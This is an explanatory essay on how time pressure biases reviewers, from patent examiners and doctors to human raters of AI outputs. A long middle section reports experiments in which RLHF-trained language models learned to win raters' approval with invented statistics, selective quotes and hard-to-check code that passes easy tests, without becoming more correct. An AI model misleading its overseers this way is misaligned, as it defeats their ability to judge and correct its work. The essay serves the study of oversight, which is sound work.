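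Suppose someone applies for a patent on an invention that another person has already published. The examiner has T hours, and writing up a rejection takes r of them. Finding the earlier publication takes m hours on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. The chance that the examiner runs out of time and grants the bad patent is

$$P(\text{grant}) = e^{-(T-r)/m}$$

If r is 10 and m is 15, an examiner with 45 hours wrongly grants 10% of such applications, and one with 23 hours grants 42%. The write-up takes 10 hours in both cases, so roughly halving the total time cuts the search from 35 hours to 13. In this model the examiner never rejects a sound application, however short the time, because there is no earlier publication to find.

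### How promotion cuts a patent examiner's hours

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) tested this question on 1.4 million US applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, which includes reading it, searching the "prior art" (earlier patents and publications), writing their decisions and answering the applicant's arguments. A junior examiner described the pressure as "essentially fighting for my life" in a 2010 consultant's report for the Patent Office.

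The Patent Office sets the expected hours according to the technology and the examiner's grade on the government pay scale. Each promotion cuts them by roughly 10–15%, which makes sense if better examiners work faster. This let Frakes and Wasserman compare the same examiner's decisions before and after a cut. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so a newly promoted examiner shouldn't receive better applications. Examiners are also promoted at different points in their careers, which helps separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

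| Grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +2.8 points | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
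| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

The grant rates cover all technologies, and examiners granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this rate would drop by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner. That would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

Grant rates jumped at each promotion from GS-12 upwards, then eventually fell among examiners who stayed in the same grade, so experience alone doesn't explain the pattern. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. They may have learned to prepare rejections faster, then lost some of the time they needed at the next promotion.

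Examiners also seem to have searched less. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of prior art found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4.0 percentage points from an average of 54.5%. The share of rejections for obviousness fell by 4.4 points from an average of 45.4%. These rejections take especially long because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Both declines are small compared with the rise in grants, though neither share measures how hard examiners searched.

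Lighter supervision is the main rival explanation for the rise in grant rates. The last two promotions let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, and supervisors may informally check less even before that. But grant rates also rose at promotions that brought no formal change in supervision. Rejections for obviousness fell most consistently, while those for unsuitable subject matter, which need no search of the prior art, didn't fall. Examiners who had just become lazy would have had less reason to cut back on one kind of rejection more than another.

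### Were the extra patents worse?

Frakes and Wasserman had no direct record of which patents were invalid, so they looked at whether owners later paid to renew their patents. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted by GS-7 examiners, and 42 points less likely after eight. The researchers infer that the extra patents were of below-average value.

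A fall in renewals is plausible, but the eight-year figure is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. Their estimates imply a grant rate of about 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so the extra patents make up about 26% of those granted at GS-14. Even if owners had abandoned every extra patent, the renewal rate would have fallen by no more than 26 points. Hurried examiners may also have done worse work on applications they would have granted anyway, or the estimate may be off, since it covers only patents issued from 2002 to 2005. Citations from later patents are even weaker evidence, because they rose slightly over the early promotions before falling, and ended up at about the GS-7 level.

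Frakes and Wasserman's later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), used a better measure of quality. It looked at US drug patents whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office, which applies similar standards but spends much more on each application. A US patent was more likely to be invalid if the European office rejected the same invention.

In the year after a US examiner's promotion, the European approval rate for the "secondary" patents they granted was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before, against an average of 86%. Secondary patents cover features such as a drug's dosage or the way patients take it. For patents on the active ingredient itself, the rate fell by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but they need longer to show that a slow-release version of a known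 drug was obvious, so the effect was larger where evidence for a rejection was harder to find. The effect also seemed weaker when the European office had acted first and its search report might have already given the US examiner that evidence.

The fall faded within a year, even though the cut in hours was permanent. Examiners may have adapted to less time, or they may have relaxed for a while after earning a promotion. In February 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application without promoting anyone, which helps separate these explanations. European approval of secondary patents then rose, while approval of active-ingredient patents didn't change.

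### Objections from other patent researchers

Senior examiners could also grant more patents because they have become better at their jobs. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) had already found that experienced examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents, often without a single rejection. The study compared different examiners at one point in time, so the pattern may have arisen because lenient examiners stayed longer.

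In a chapter of *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019), Wilson-deGrazia, Nicholas Pairolero and Mike Teodorescu give a more favourable account. Experienced examiners often agree on a wording change with the applicant and then approve the application at the first round. They find that learning to do this accounts for most of the rise in first-round approvals, without a loss of quality. An approval with no rejection on file may therefore reflect useful work that earlier researchers took for a rubber stamp.

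This objection is reasonable for first-round approvals. It is less convincing for final grants, and it doesn't explain why European examiners rejected more of the same inventions soon after a US examiner's promotion. The chapter also found that examination quality differed between junior and GS-14 examiners.

In *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, Matcham models the whole process and concludes that screening works relatively well, largely because examiners are motivated to do it properly. This is compatible with time pressure having an effect, since a motivated examiner can reject most bad applications but still let more of them through with less time for each.

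### When hurried examiners reject instead

Haste also had the opposite effect at the same office. Examiners have to meet a quota every two weeks, and many used to finish a batch of first-round reviews on the last day. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) reports that these rushed reviews more often ended in "shotgun" rejections, which were poorly argued and easy for the applicant to overcome. Before a 2011 reform, the approval rate for reviews finished on the last day was 60–100% lower, relative to the average.

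An examiner risks little by issuing a weak rejection in the first round, because the applicant replies and the examiner can do the proper work later. Since a grant is final, the quickest safe approach is to reject provisionally at the start, then grant at the end if there is still no good argument against the application. The main harm from the early rejections was delay. In *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman attributed almost a sixth of the annual growth in the office's backlog to such procrastination.

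Examiners may also have saved borderline applications for the last day, which would explain some of the rejections even if examiners hadn't rushed. In 2011, the Patent Office added bonuses based on how many days reviews took. The share of first-round reviews finished on the last day fell by about half, and the difference in approval rates almost disappeared. Comparisons with European decisions showed no loss of accuracy.

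### Inspectors who find less late in the day

Recording a violation takes a food inspector longer than recording nothing, because the inspector has to identify it, document it and often discuss it with the manager. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent on inspections that day, and when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They also worked faster when they stayed at work later than usual, according to agri007's *Meat inspection varies* (2018), a blog post about the research.

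Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting an unrelated kitchen with poor compliance. Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effect of the previous visit doubled. Because the 11% combines both changes, it doesn't measure the effect of time pressure alone.

Projections of the harm are less reliable. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports that better schedules could prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital admissions. A long-standing US government estimate is that foodborne illness causes 48 million cases a year, so better schedules would have to prevent about 40% of them. A reduction that large is hard to believe when the change only modestly increases the number of violations inspectors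 record.

### Doctors who prescribe and auditors who sign

Writing a prescription can take a clinic doctor less time than explaining why a patient doesn't need one. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues studied 21,867 visits by adults with acute respiratory infections, many of which don't respond to antibiotics. Prescribing rose through each morning and afternoon session, and about 5% more patients received antibiotics at the end of a session than at the start, according to HealthDay's *Docs More Likely to Prescribe Unneeded Antibiotics Later in Day* (2014).

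Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* gives a larger figure for the same study, a 26% higher likelihood in the fourth hour than in the first. The two figures agree if the 26% refers to odds, since 26% higher odds would raise a prescribing rate of 42% to just under 48%. Linder attributed the rise to doctors getting worn down, but time of day can't separate tiredness from a shortage of time. According to the health software company athenahealth, Hannah Neprash found a similar pattern in more than 175,000 visits, with doctors 19% more likely to prescribe antibiotics by the 24th appointment of the day.

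Neprash and Michael Barnett then examined lateness directly, using 678,319 appointments for patients who had a new painful condition and no opioid prescription in the past year (figures from Science Codex's *Does appointment time influence primary care opioid prescribing?*). Doctors prescribed opioids in 4.4% of appointments that started less than ten minutes late and in 5.2% of those that started at least an hour late, a difference of about one prescription per 125 appointments. The rate also rose over the day, from 4.0% in the first three appointments to 5.3% in the 19th to 21st.

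In *Appointment Timing and Opioid Prescribing* (2018), Neprash and Barnett suggest that avoiding opioids can take a lot of counselling, whereas a prescription is a "quick win". When doctors ran late, prescriptions for anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen did not rise as opioid prescriptions did, and nor did referrals to physical therapy (Neprash and Barnett (2019), *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*). This suggests that late doctors were not simply prescribing more of everything. Ibuprofen takes no longer to prescribe than an opioid, so the time needed to write a prescription can't be the whole explanation. An opioid may save time mainly by ending the conversation with a patient in pain.

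Auditors can take an even easier shortcut by recording a check as done without doing it. In *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, Raghunathan (1991) surveyed staff at the eight largest accounting firms of the time about signing off steps before completing the required work. The practice was "not uncommon", though apparently not frequent. Willett and Page later asked UK auditors why they considered using irregular methods that could lead to early sign-off. Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues report that 60.5% cited budget pressure, 41.1% unimportant work and 30.3% boring work.

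These figures come from what auditors were willing to admit, so they may understate the problem. They don't measure how often an early sign-off hid a real error. Since auditors named unimportant work so often, they may mostly skip checks that rarely find anything. That saves time at little risk if they judge the checks correctly, but rare faults will get through if they misjudge them.

A second response to a tight budget is to finish the work and report fewer hours. *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) surveyed staff at the four largest UK audit firms about both responses. Under-reporting can protect the quality of one audit, but it makes the budget look sufficient, so the firm has no reason to allow more time for the next. People who rate AI outputs create the same false record when they work unpaid minutes to finish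 a check.

### The parole study as a warning

Linder's research began with his interest in a study of judges, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day* (2014). In 2011, Danziger and colleagues reported on Israeli parole hearings, which two food breaks divided into three sessions a day. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break (Collins, in *Hungry judges*). *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (Corbyn) describes denial as the easy option for tired, hungry judges. However, the order of cases was not random, which makes the pattern weaker evidence that judges chose the verdict that took less effort.

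The order of cases was not random. Critics who interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison officials learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. These prisoners made up about a third of cases in the critics' data and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had a lawyer. Some of the decline in success rates within a session therefore reflects the placement of prisoners without lawyers at the end.

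*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* explains that part of the decline may also be a statistical artefact if approvals take longer than denials. Suppose a denial takes five minutes, an approval takes ten, a session lasts 40, and any case that would overrun waits until after the break. A session can then include an eighth case only if all eight are denials. The approval rate for eighth cases is therefore 0%, even if the judges never tire and decide every case on its merits.

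The same problem could affect studies that count a doctor's appointments. If prescribing shortens visits, doctors will reach a 21st patient more often on days when they prescribe a lot. Advance booking limits this effect. The effect also can't easily explain the result for lateness, because quick prescribing should make doctors run less late.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, avoided the first problem by using cases ordered by software. The researchers also checked whether repayment rates varied with the time of day a loan was decided. The patent studies have a similar strength because applications were assigned almost at random. The evidence from inspectors and clinics is weaker, because the businesses and patients seen late in the day may differ from those seen early.

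### Which verdict costs an AI rater less work?

The rule to test is that hurried overseers favour the verdict that takes them less work. To apply it, a developer would time how long people need to complete each verdict, including any search, written explanation, follow-up questions and appeal. If the rule holds for an agent's actions, time pressure should lead to more approvals when only refusals need an explanation, and more rejections when only approvals need a signed checklist.

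An experiment could give raters the same mix of sound and faulty AI outputs and randomly assign each rater one minute or ten per output. Separately, it would assign raters to write a reason for each rejection, for each approval or for neither. If the difference in effort between approving and rejecting affects decisions, the short limit should raise approvals among raters who must justify rejections and lower them among those who must justify approvals.

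This would also distinguish unequal effort from the bias towards polish. If hurried raters give too little weight to depth quality, polished but faulty outputs should be rated higher relative to plain but sound ones under all three rules. Changing the paperwork would then alter how many outputs raters approve but would not correct their ranking.

Comparisons between two answers need a slightly different test, since choosing either one usually takes the same click. The effort differs when raters have to explain their choice. Writing "It is longer and better organised" takes a few seconds, but establishing that "the other answer gives the wrong dose" may take ten minutes. Requiring explanations could therefore strengthen the preference for surface quality unless raters also get the time to find better reasons.

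## What happens when people judge AI outputs against the clock?

People who have a few minutes to judge each AI output approve many wrong ones, and they approve more after a developer has trained the model to win approval. In some experiments, people with less time followed wrong AI advice more often, but in others the time limit made no difference or had the opposite effect.

### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

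In the best-known experiment, Wen and colleagues asked people to check the work of two language models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged these answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The other model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own test inputs. Each task covered 250 questions, and raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

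The raters had advantages over ordinary ones. They had a reason to be accurate, because they earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and only $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had also tried out 45 people for the first task and 20 for the second, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model.

Wen and colleagues trained the models with three rewards. For answers, one reward model learned from the judgments of people who had no time limit, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests available.

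| | Answers, reward from untimed verdicts | Answers, reward from Arena votes | Programs, reward from two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved (misses) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

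The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare outputs on the same questions. After the model's training, raters also approved wrong answers with 100% confidence more often.

The outputs themselves hardly became more correct. For the model trained on Arena votes, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a 1.8-point fall in correctness beside the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the share of wrong verdicts, we can work out which outputs gained from the extra approval. Let M be the number of wrong answers approved per 100 outputs, and R the number of correct answers rejected. Then M + R is the number of wrong verdicts, and M − R is the number of approvals minus the number of correct answers:

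$$\Delta M = \frac{7.4 + (9.4 + 1.8)}{2} = 9.3, \qquad \Delta R = \frac{7.4 - (9.4 + 1.8)}{2} = -1.9$$

Of the 9.4 extra approvals per 100 answers, 9.3 were for wrong answers. The raters became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more willing to approve, they would also have accepted many more of the correct answers they used to reject.

When the reward came from untimed verdicts, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than chance. Random error alone would push the error rate towards 50% but not past it, so this result suggests bias, although with 250 questions the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

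### How wrong outputs won approval

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters found the later evidence more convincing. In one case, the trained model used invented economic figures to argue for a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and a rater approved it because the "statement and statistics" seemed to show that it was right. Other arguments quoted real lines from the passage selectively, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, an easily spotted contradiction that became less common with training.

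Raters judged programs largely by running a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program in a pilot study. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the results of two easy tests, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters. The correlation was only 0.49 with the full set of tests, which determined whether a program was correct. So when experienced programmers checked for ten minutes, their verdicts reflected whether a program passed easy tests more closely than whether it was correct.

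After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were harder to read because they had fewer functions and more tangled branches and loops. In one pair of programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the full tests and the later one passed 26.8%. The rater found the fault in the earlier program because it was clearly structured and they could see where to look. The later program was too convoluted to follow, so the rater relied on tests, and it passed them all.

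The trained programs were therefore legible without being checkable.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. More outputs were correct, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and misses increased much less than with the other rewards. Training had rewarded only the choice of option, so the explanations for answers were often unconvincing, and raters tended to say they were unsure. This was the only kind of training that clearly made the models better at their tasks, but a developer who judged progress by approval would have seen little benefit in it.

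### How much of this was due to time?

The experiment can't show how many errors raters missed because of haste, since every rater of a given task had the same time limit. Three minutes was short for the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. A rater reading 240 words a minute could finish only about a fifth of a passage in that time. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they might have caught more errors with more time.

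Many of the programmers, by contrast, must have stopped before the 600-second limit, since they spent an average of 540 seconds on programs from before training and 558 on later ones. Presumably they had seen their tests pass and thought they were done. A longer limit might not have helped them much unless they had also known which harder tests to try.

The misleading outputs also did not depend on hurried ratings in training. None of the three rewards came from people working against a timer, though Wen and colleagues note that Arena-style voters may spend only about a minute. Misses rose by 24.1 points when the reward model was trained to imitate unhurried judges and by 23.5 points when it was trained on Arena votes.

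Both models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. One was built on Llama 2, from 2023, and the other on DeepSeek-Coder, described in a 2024 paper. Today's models would get far more of these questions right. Their remaining errors may be harder to notice, but we can't tell from these results.

### A dispute over the training

Unhurried ratings may have failed to help because the reward model was never given the passages. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that much of the misleading behaviour could be due to bugs. During training, the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient in 86–88% of cases. Both reward models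 for this task judged the arguments without any of the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn to favour arguments that sound right but has no way to learn which option is right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, which had learned from Arena votes. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, gave both models the whole passage, and had Llama reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but brought back the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing text therefore explains much of why the original model didn't improve.

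Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters also work with limited information. They have a point, since someone with three minutes can't read a whole passage, and a reward model that isn't given the passage is in a similar position. But a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way of answering, and the paper didn't mention that it had trained on such questions.

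This criticism mainly affects claims about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval can encourage such outputs in principle, and they didn't repeat the human-rater part of the experiment. Whatever made the arguments persuasive, people who had three minutes to judge them approved many more of the wrong ones after the model was trained.

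The finding about unreadable programs is less certain. In training, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A model could learn to write dense code to fit that limit, even if raters had no influence on its style. Chandna and colleagues made some smaller checks on the programming task but didn't retrain the model without these restrictions, so it's unclear how much the restrictions affected the result.

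### Confident wording hides mistakes

A confident tone can hide errors even when the task stays the same. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers told several 2023 language models to write authoritatively or cautiously, and did not show these instructions to the crowdworkers who judged the results. One group of workers marked errors while another rated overall quality. The researchers then themselves checked about 300 examples for each type of error.

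Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for confident answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers saw fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, but their tone made them seem less accurate to the crowdworkers.

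People's first impression of one quality also affects how they judge others. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. They agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is complete agreement) than about whether the model had refused to answer (0.94), which is easy to see at once.

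The researchers didn't vary how long people had, so the results can't show whether time pressure strengthens the effect of tone. Their own error labels were also not strictly neutral, because they had designed the experiment. But they did identify tone as a surface feature that a hurried rater could mistake for accuracy.

### People also miss errors without a timer

Removing the deadline doesn't guarantee careful checking. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with AI-written answers and asked, with no time limit, whether each answer was correct. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, so even the longest took well under a minute to read. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch.

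| Length of explanation | Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 95% confidence interval | Correct answers recognised as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% |

Participants therefore missed about half of the errors at the best length and three-quarters at the worst. Medium-length explanations may help because they give people enough reasoning to check without hiding the error. But the seven wrong answers were split across three lengths, so each length had only two or three, and one unusually obvious error could have produced the advantage. The experiment is better evidence that people miss errors in short texts than that any particular length is ideal.

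People may also spend less time on an AI's wrong answers, even though those need the most scrutiny. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered difficult questions with the help of an AI answer. When the answer came without sources or an explanation, they agreed with 78% of wrong answers and 67% of correct ones. They also felt more confident about questions with wrong answers and spent less time on them, an average of 53 seconds compared with 63 for questions with correct answers.

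The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, and they warn that wrong answers may not seem more plausible in general. Still, the result shows a weakness in letting raters set their own pace, because raters slow down when something looks odd and a plausible mistake doesn't.

### Experiments that changed the time limit

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how much time people got to check an AI prediction. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, based on ten facts about each student. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 more with an AI prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, depending on the block, and the blocks came in random order. They couldn't move on before the time was up.

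In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Participants had learned enough from practice to recognise many of these as wrong. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when given 10 seconds and 67% when given 25 seconds. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so more time made them better at picking out the planted errors, not just more suspicious.

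The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a gain of 1.5 to 27 percentage points between the shortest and longest time limits. Extra time also seems to have helped only with errors that participants knew how to spot. Based on the published accuracy figure, about seven of the 28 unaltered predictions were also wrong, but participants with 25 seconds were no more likely to reject unaltered predictions.

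*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with logic puzzles, in which people used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers, which suggested but didn't enforce a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy here is an average score, with half a point for the inferior medicine.

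| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice shown first** | | |
| Flawed advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 |
| **Advice shown after an initial answer** | | |
| Flawed advice followed | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 79 | 55 |
| **No advice** | | |
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 86 | 44 |

People who saw the advice first followed flawed recommendations 18 percentage points more often when they had a timer. Their overall accuracy barely changed, partly because only 40% of puzzles came with flawed advice, so the increase affected about seven puzzles in 100. A manager who tracked average accuracy could easily overlook this increase. If an AI system's mistakes are rare but serious, those seven cases may matter more than the average.

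The same table also gives a reason to rely on AI under pressure. The timer was associated with a 15-point fall in accuracy when people had no advice. With advice, the fall was only three points, and people got through almost twice as many puzzles. People who are short of time can sensibly follow a recommendation that is usually good, just as they can sensibly judge an output by its polish when polish usually goes with substance.

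In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. When people saw the advice first, they followed 51% of flawed advice without a timer and 56% with one, which was not a significant difference. But people who had worked with a timer kept working faster after it was gone, which may have hidden part of the effect. If raters behave similarly, giving them extra time for a few important items may not undo habits formed under a quota.

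### When a deadline doesn't increase reliance on AI

Time pressure can also make people rely less on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people first answered on their own, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. Giving people less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI, but giving them less time to consider the recommendation usually reduced their reliance.

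These results fit the rule from patent offices and clinics that people in a hurry favour whichever verdict takes less work. Accepting advice that comes first saves people from solving the problem, while keeping an answer they already have saves them from reconsidering it. In the puzzle experiment, the timer had a smaller effect when advice came second, as this rule predicts. But the rule doesn't explain the results from another group, which sometimes saw advice first, sometimes second and sometimes not at all. In that group, people with a timer followed 44% of flawed recommendations, compared with 50% for those without.

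Experts can also follow AI advice more closely without changing more of their verdicts. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did so first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI system. They judged half of the images in each round under a time limit. The researchers modelled each final estimate F as a weighted average of the expert's own earlier estimate I and the AI's estimate A:

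$$F = (1-\omega)\,I + \omega A$$

An expert who ignores the AI has an ω of 0, and one who copies its estimate has an ω of 1. Experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Time pressure increased that weight, but they still gave their own estimate slightly more.

The researchers also checked whether experts placed each sample on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. In about 7% of the assessments made with AI, an expert who had been right without it switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it made the experts' estimates in these cases less accurate.

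Both can be true. Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, the expert first estimates 20% and the AI says 60%. With an ω of 0.5, the expert's final estimate is 40%, and with an ω of 0.6 it is 44%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of 25%, so the number of wrong verdicts stays the same while the error grows from 20 to 24 percentage points. That change would show up in a score out of 100 but not in an approve-or-reject decision.

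The AI system improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which examined confirmation bias in the same kind of task, found that experts were more inclined to follow the AI when its estimate was close to their own. Time pressure weakened this bias while increasing their overall reliance on the AI. They became more willing to accept an AI estimate that contradicted their own, which can help or hurt depending on whether the AI is right.

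Earlier research is just as divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely on it less, and they conclude that the effect may depend on the task.

More time can also bring little benefit to people who start from an AI system's work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying a decision, using a set of documents, some less trustworthy than others. Participants could use a chatbot from the start, only in the last third of the time, or not at all.

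People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when the limit was 10 minutes, but when it was 30 minutes they wrote worse ones and remembered less of the documents. The longer limit greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for those who began with the chatbot. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they seem not to have noticed these effects.

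Writing an essay is a different task from rating one, but raters also start with finished AI work. If they form a view from the first answer they read, a longer time limit may give them more time to confirm that view. Having them work out part of the answer before they see the AI's version may help more, although this is harder if they lack the knowledge.

### From following advice to choosing between answers

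None of the experiments described here randomly assigned raters different amounts of time to choose the better of two AI answers, which is the kind of choice that supplies preference data for reward models. Experiments on advice can't fully replace such a test, because someone who sees one recommendation can save time by accepting it. A rater comparing two answers needs another quick way to decide, and might go by length, tone or which answer comes first.

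We also can't learn much about the effect of polish from the time-limit experiments. In the student and alien tasks, wrong recommendations had the same format as correct ones, so the results show how haste affects checking, not how it affects people's preference for good presentation. Wen and colleagues did study outputs that had become more persuasive, but they gave everyone rating a given task the same time limit.

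A study combining the two designs would show raters pairs of answers in which the more polished one is worse, with time limits set at random. If raters with a short limit chose the better answer less than half the time, and raters with a longer limit chose it more than half the time, time pressure would be biasing their preferences towards polish.

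## How does a bias in ratings become a habit of the trained model?

Training can turn a mistake that raters make on some outputs into a habit that the model shows in most of its own. A reward model learns whatever the ratings have in common, including a neglect of depth quality, and training then makes the language model produce more of what the reward model scores highly. In the earlier example, raters with one minute misjudged about a quarter of the pairs in which one output was more polished, and a model trained on their choices learns to write the kind of output they misjudge.

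### Dividing a limited effort

Raters in that example scored each output as S + wD, where S is its surface quality, D is its depth quality, and w is the weight they gave to depth. With one minute per output, w was 1/6. If developers fit a reward model to enough of these ratings, it learns the same weights.

Suppose the language model has a limited effort to divide between the two qualities. An answer of fixed length, for instance, has only so much room for both reassuring phrases and careful working. Let the model be able to produce any output for which S² + D² = 2. The best of these is balanced, with S = 1, D = 1 and a true value of 2. But training rewards S + wD, and the output with the highest reward has

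$$S = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+w^2}}, \qquad D = wS$$

The trained model's ratio of depth to surface therefore equals the weight that raters gave to depth. With one-minute ratings, the model settles at about S = 1.4 and D = 0.23. The table shows the results for longer checks, with training starting from the balanced output each time.

| Time per rating | Weight on depth | Depth after training (1 before) | Raters' score, before → after | True value after training (2 before) |
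|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.17 → 1.43 | 1.63 |
| 3 minutes | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.38 → 1.51 | 1.82 |
| 5 minutes | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.50 → 1.58 | 1.90 |
| 15 minutes | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.75 → 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 45 minutes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 → 1.90 | 2.00 |

The less time raters have, the more their score rises and the more the true value falls. Raters who were noisy but gave depth its full weight would leave the model at the balanced output. Most of the value is lost when checks are very short. Extending a check from one minute to three recovers about half of the lost value, while extending it from 15 minutes to 45 adds only 0.02. For outputs that take ten times as long to check, all the times in the table would be ten times as long.

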